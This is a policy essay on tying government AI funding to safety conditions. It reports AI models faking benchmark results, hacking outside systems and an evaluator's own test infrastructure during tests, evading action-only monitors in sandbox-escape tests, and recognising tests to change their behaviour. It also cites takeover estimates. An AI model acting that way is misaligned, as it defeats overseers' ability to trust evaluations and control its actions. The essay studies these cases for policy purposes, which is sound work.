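The leading American developers need the government's money much less. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A $200 million Pentagon contract is less than 1 per cent of the funding it sought.

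Such a contract may still matter because of the market access and prestige that come with it. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, it threatened the company's access to a whole market. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's public stance in February 2026 could have seriously damaged its future. A military contract may also reassure banks or hospitals that a supplier is secure, but there is little evidence of how much business this brings.

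Companies that want political favour can also be led to accept more scrutiny. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models early. A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that the administration might tighten its oversight. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government* argues that companies signed such deals to avoid a dispute like Anthropic's. If so, the government can get safety concessions from rich companies without paying them.

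Even without a subsidy, these companies face strong pressure to hurry. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general cites 80 incidents and alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These claims are untested in court, but if they are true, commercial competition explains the behaviour better than public money does. A modest federal bonus for speed would add little to that pressure, as Gan's model also suggests.

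### What the terms can measure

South Korea's contest rewards benchmark scores and the Pentagon's memo rewards quick delivery, so the published terms mostly fit the second premise. AI adds a complication that steamships did not, because developers also train their models by rewarding measured results. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that rewarding models for user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores encourages cheating and overconfidence. A government that pays for benchmark scores may reward a developer for training a model that cheats.

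The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an extreme case of this after it accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking test. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, ten of which are impossible because of mistakes like this. An honest model that solves 60 tasks scores 60, while an equally able model that also fakes eight of the impossible ones scores 68 unless someone notices. A few points can decide the contest, so the difference could be worth six months of computing power.

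A funder can measure some parts of safety, such as how a developer protects its models from theft, how quickly it reports incidents and how much computing power it uses for safety research. The risk of losing control of a model is much harder to measure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring it. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests.

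### How much safety the funder can see

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk.

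Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that relied on the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

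A second review gave METR more access but the public less of the evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a payment had depended on staying below that threshold, whether Anthropic received it could have depended on who judged the models.

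Monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

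The sandbox tests show what models can do when asked, not how often they would try it unprompted. But funders still need a way to check whether a model is safe, and the institute says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

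Sometimes the developer does not know about a failure either. In January 2026, an early version of one of Anthropic's Claude models broke into another organisation's computer system during a hacking test. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August. It had already searched about 141,000 records of model activity and disclosed three similar cases, but that search had missed some records.

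Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models, so the result depends partly on how well it recognises their misconduct. Still, a funder that could search such records would know far more than earlier funders did. The Post Office, for example, had no comparable record of every decision an air mail pilot made.

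The US government is poorly equipped to test frontier AI. Its testing centre, the Commerce Department's CAISSI, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official language. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One per cent of the maximum value of the Pentagon's four 2025 AI contracts, or $8 million, would almost double its budget for a year.

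AISI has more money but needs the companies' consent to test their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that both companies might not give AISI their newest models to test. It would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

### Whether the funder would stop the work

Governments sometimes stop paying AI developers. South Korea dropped teams from its contest and the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, but neither did so because of a safety failure.

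The American government's handling of its own safety review is better evidence for the fourth premise. On 21 May 2026, President Trump was due to sign an order on testing new models. The White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. He signed it on 2 June, after the White House cut the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

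The testing centre has also moved closer to the White House, which recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, the people who judge a model's safety would be working more closely with officials who want American developers to win.

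The premise is harder to judge in South Korea, because the ministry has not yet had to decide whether to drop a team over a safety finding. It wants at least one team to succeed, but with three left it could drop one and still have two. Ending support will be harder once the ministry is a shareholder in a single frontier developer.

### Faster repairs and wider harm

Developers can correct software much faster than Cunard could have moved the Lusitania's bulkheads. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July 2026 and by 31 August had published a list of changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it the same day. A hurried release is therefore less dangerous than a badly designed ship, provided someone notices the problem in time.

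The advantage disappears if anyone can download the model. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. South Korea may therefore need stricter tests before release if its frontier developer distributes models this way.

Developers can also test a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas shipbuilders could not repeatedly sink a liner to test whether passengers could escape. But unlike a ship, a model can behave differently when it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found some of its models recognised tests and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than researchers realise.

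The possible harm is also much wider. The Arctic's passengers and crew had at least chosen to board the ship, but OpenAI's models affected outsiders when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into an Australian government website. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks a group of out-of-control models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

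Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is much more sceptical, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones. It finds little evidence that the models in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. On either view, much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer's customers and staff, so the developer has less reason to prevent it.

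Shavell's problem of limited liability is worse for the companies that depend most on public money. A company worth $1.4 trillion could compensate the victims of almost any hacking incident, though not of an AI takeover. A subsidised startup might be unable to pay for a single large hacking incident.

Employees may provide a check that the old contracts lacked. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. They have more power than most of the pilots in Alaska did, because rival developers want to hire them. But the air mail pilots' 1919 settlement gave them the right to stop flights in bad weather, and the letter gives no employee a similar right to stop a release.

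### Safety conditions that governments have tried

Recent American measures differ in who judges safety and what that person can do about a bad result. The table also includes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which Congress has not adopted.

| Measure | Who judges | Who can stop the work | What happens after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on AI data centres, January to July 2025 | Federal agencies and the developer | The agencies, through the terms of a lease | President Trump revoked the order first |
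| CHIPS Act clawbacks | The Commerce Department | The company, though the department can take back its money | The department recovers money if a factory is late |
| Federal testing before release, 2026 | Federal agencies | The developer | The developer can go ahead after 30 days at most |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's staff, its auditor and its board | The company | Nothing automatic |
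| OpenAI's proposed federal law | The federal testing centre | The developer | The developer can release the model untested |

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025, came closest to making public support depend on the safety of AI models. It offered developers federal land for very large data centres. In return, developers would have had to secure the sites, protect the models on them from theft, and help evaluate the national-security risks of models they developed there.

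President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, promised data-centre projects faster permits and possible loans, grants and tax incentives, but set no comparable condition on models. Biden's order lasted six months, which was too short to build a data centre, so nobody found out whether its conditions would have worked. The conditions might have lasted longer in a signed lease, which would have bound the next president as Cunard's agreement bound later governments.

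The CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds American semiconductor factories, has conditions with more legal force. It requires the Commerce Department to take back a company's award if the company greatly expands its chipmaking in China or certain other countries within ten years. A company can also lose its award for sharing sensitive technology with those countries. These rules protect national security rather than public safety, but they show that Congress can attach a strong clawback to a strategic subsidy.

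The act also requires the department to recover some or all of the money if a company misses its construction dates, unless events outside the company's control caused the delay. A similar rule for AI would need an explicit exemption for safety delays. Otherwise, a developer that postponed a release because of a worrying test result might have to repay its grant.

A government can also bargain away a clawback. In August 2025, the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel's shares in exchange for grants. Intel announced that the deal would remove the clawback and profit-sharing terms from $2.2 billion it had already received. The government thus gave up one way to discipline a company in whose success it now had a stake.

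### Testing and the White House accord

The government's tests of AI models do not depend on funding. Under the May 2026 agreements, Google, Microsoft and xAI let the Commerce Department's centre examine versions of their models with weakened or disabled safeguards. This helps testers learn what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

Trump's June order added a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency set the tests and decide which models are capable enough to qualify for review, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The tests are classified, which makes them harder to train for but also harder for outsiders to assess.

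The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. In the order, Trump wrote that his administration refused to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that officials completed the testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents breached several companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials did not publish the framework, so the public does not know what counts as a bad result.

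On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee provide oversight. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

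The companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by then. The White House announced no penalty for missing these dates.

Even so, the accord may have had some effect. OpenAI has given four outside organisations, including METR, access to its internal systems, and said this supports its commitments under the accord. But it was also under pressure from the Hugging Face incident and facing California's lawsuit, so it might have given them access anyway.

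Testing before release would not have prevented the four Anthropic incidents, because they all happened during tests. Another Claude model took unauthorised actions on the internet while AISI was testing it. A safety requirement that applies only at release leaves out the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A funder could cover that period by making its payments depend on how the developer uses models internally.

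### When the deadline passes

OpenAI's proposed law would require federal testing of the most capable models. The testing centre could recommend changes but not block a release. If the centre missed its testing deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the rule would be weakest when the centre was busiest. If the centre can test two models a month and five developers each submit one at the same time, three models could reach the public untested. This could happen without any coordination, because competing companies often release models close together.

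Khan suggests giving the centre a time-limited extension instead. In this example, another month would let it test two more models, leaving only one untested. The centre would still need more money. A draft bill in the House implies about $100 million a year, ten times its current budget. Khan expects the hardest part to be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's deadline, because without one a slow or hostile agency could hold back a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the decision has real value, but thinks losing the only binding way to hold back a model is a real setback for safety. She notes that penalties after a catastrophe would not undo it.

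Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system that would resemble aircraft regulation. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Khan contrasts this with OpenAI's plan. Each company would have to obey the law it was proposing, so each had an interest in the details.

A funder can delay payment without forbidding anything, which is simpler than either company's law. If the tests were late, the developer could release the model at its own expense and receive the money only if the model later passed. This would restrain a company that needed the money, but OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford to wait.

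### Conditions that funders could add

Some proposals would attach obligations directly to public money. Brookings argues that publicly financed AI infrastructure should be open to all users on fair terms, as Congress eventually required of the railroads. Open access would help competition but would not make the models safer. OpenAI's plan includes a condition on government purchases, though Khan points out that the condition relies on testing methods that do not yet exist.

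A condition on how developers use computing power would be easier to check. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies eventually use at least 25 per cent of their computing power for safety research and 70 per cent for serving customers. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. Companies would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models' capabilities would gain little, because rivals could copy the results.

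The group suggests starting with about 5 per cent for safety. If South Korea applied this to its contest, a team with 1,000 chips would have to devote the equivalent of 50 to published safety research. Because the ministry supplies the chips, it could probably check their use more easily than the US government could inspect a private data centre. An outside auditor would judge compliance, and the ministry could take back the chips from a team that failed. The condition would apply at all times, so a team could not ignore it once a deadline had passed.

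The group proposes a law that covers every leading company, while a funding condition could bind only the companies that take the money. The condition could still require those companies to report failures that occur during internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues support this kind of legal requirement. A funder could write the same requirement into a contract without waiting for Congress.

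A clause that cuts a subsidy after a safety incident should penalize a company more for failing to report the incident than for the incident itself. If a company lost its funding whenever it reported a failure, it would have a strong reason not to look for failures. The US Energy Department already considers self-reporting when it cuts a contractor's fee.

### Could developers game a safety score?

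If subsidies depend on a safety score, developers could raise the score without making their models safer. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Models can also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Gaming could make a safety test much less informative to a funder. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test passes 95 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If gaming raises the pass rate for dangerous models to 60 per cent, that chance rises to almost 7 per cent. The funder would have learned little from the test, but might feel reassured enough to pay for a faster release.

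The best reply is to rely less on scores. A government can require access for outside investigators, protection against theft and published safety research, all of which are harder to fake than good behaviour in a test. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can check their judgement. The remaining tests should be secret and serve as a minimum requirement, so that a developer still has a reason to train for the pass mark but not for a higher score.

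This reply works better for some dangers than others. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model would try to escape human control, a contract can't make payment depend on it. Until the tests improve, the funder can only decline to pay for greater capability.

### Would the conditions favour large companies?

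Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than startups can. A $3 million audit would use a tenth of what a South Korean team receives in six months, but only 0.01 per cent of the private funding OpenAI was seeking. Khan compares audits and tests to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. Established companies could also help write the standards to fit their own methods.

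A subsidy can avoid the first problem more easily than a law can, because the funder can pay for the audit as well as the project. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for the government to do the testing itself. The strictest conditions could apply only to the most capable models, which most startups do not train.

The influence over standards is harder to remove because most of the experts work for the companies. Khan recommends that a public body publish the testing methods and have the final say over them. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could also use subjective judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked, which is a realistic concern after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Rules about computing power would be harder to abuse in this way because they apply the same threshold to every company.

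### What would delay cost?

Waiting for safety checks also delays the benefits of AI. Winter and Bullock (2026) use nuclear power as an example in *Radical Optionality*. They blame excessive regulation for keeping plants from being cost-effective, and think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. They also argue that if democracies restrict AI, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue to develop it.

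Delay also puts a single company at a disadvantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to selected partners to improve their defences. He estimates that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Rivals that did not wait could have taken its customers.

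Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm it might prevent. Suppose that holding back a model for a month costs society $5 billion in lost benefits. If the feared accident would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. If the accident would cost only $10 billion, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 50 percentage points. This is a good reason to delay models only for the most serious dangers and deal with smaller ones after release.

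A funder can also shorten the delay by paying for testing capacity in advance and starting tests during development, just as the vaccine programme paid for manufacturing during the trials. Winter and Bullock favour this kind of preparation. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the government's ability to understand AI and act if necessary. Hiring staff and building secure laboratories takes years, so a government that funds faster AI first and testing later will have little choice but to miss its deadlines or approve models without adequate testing.
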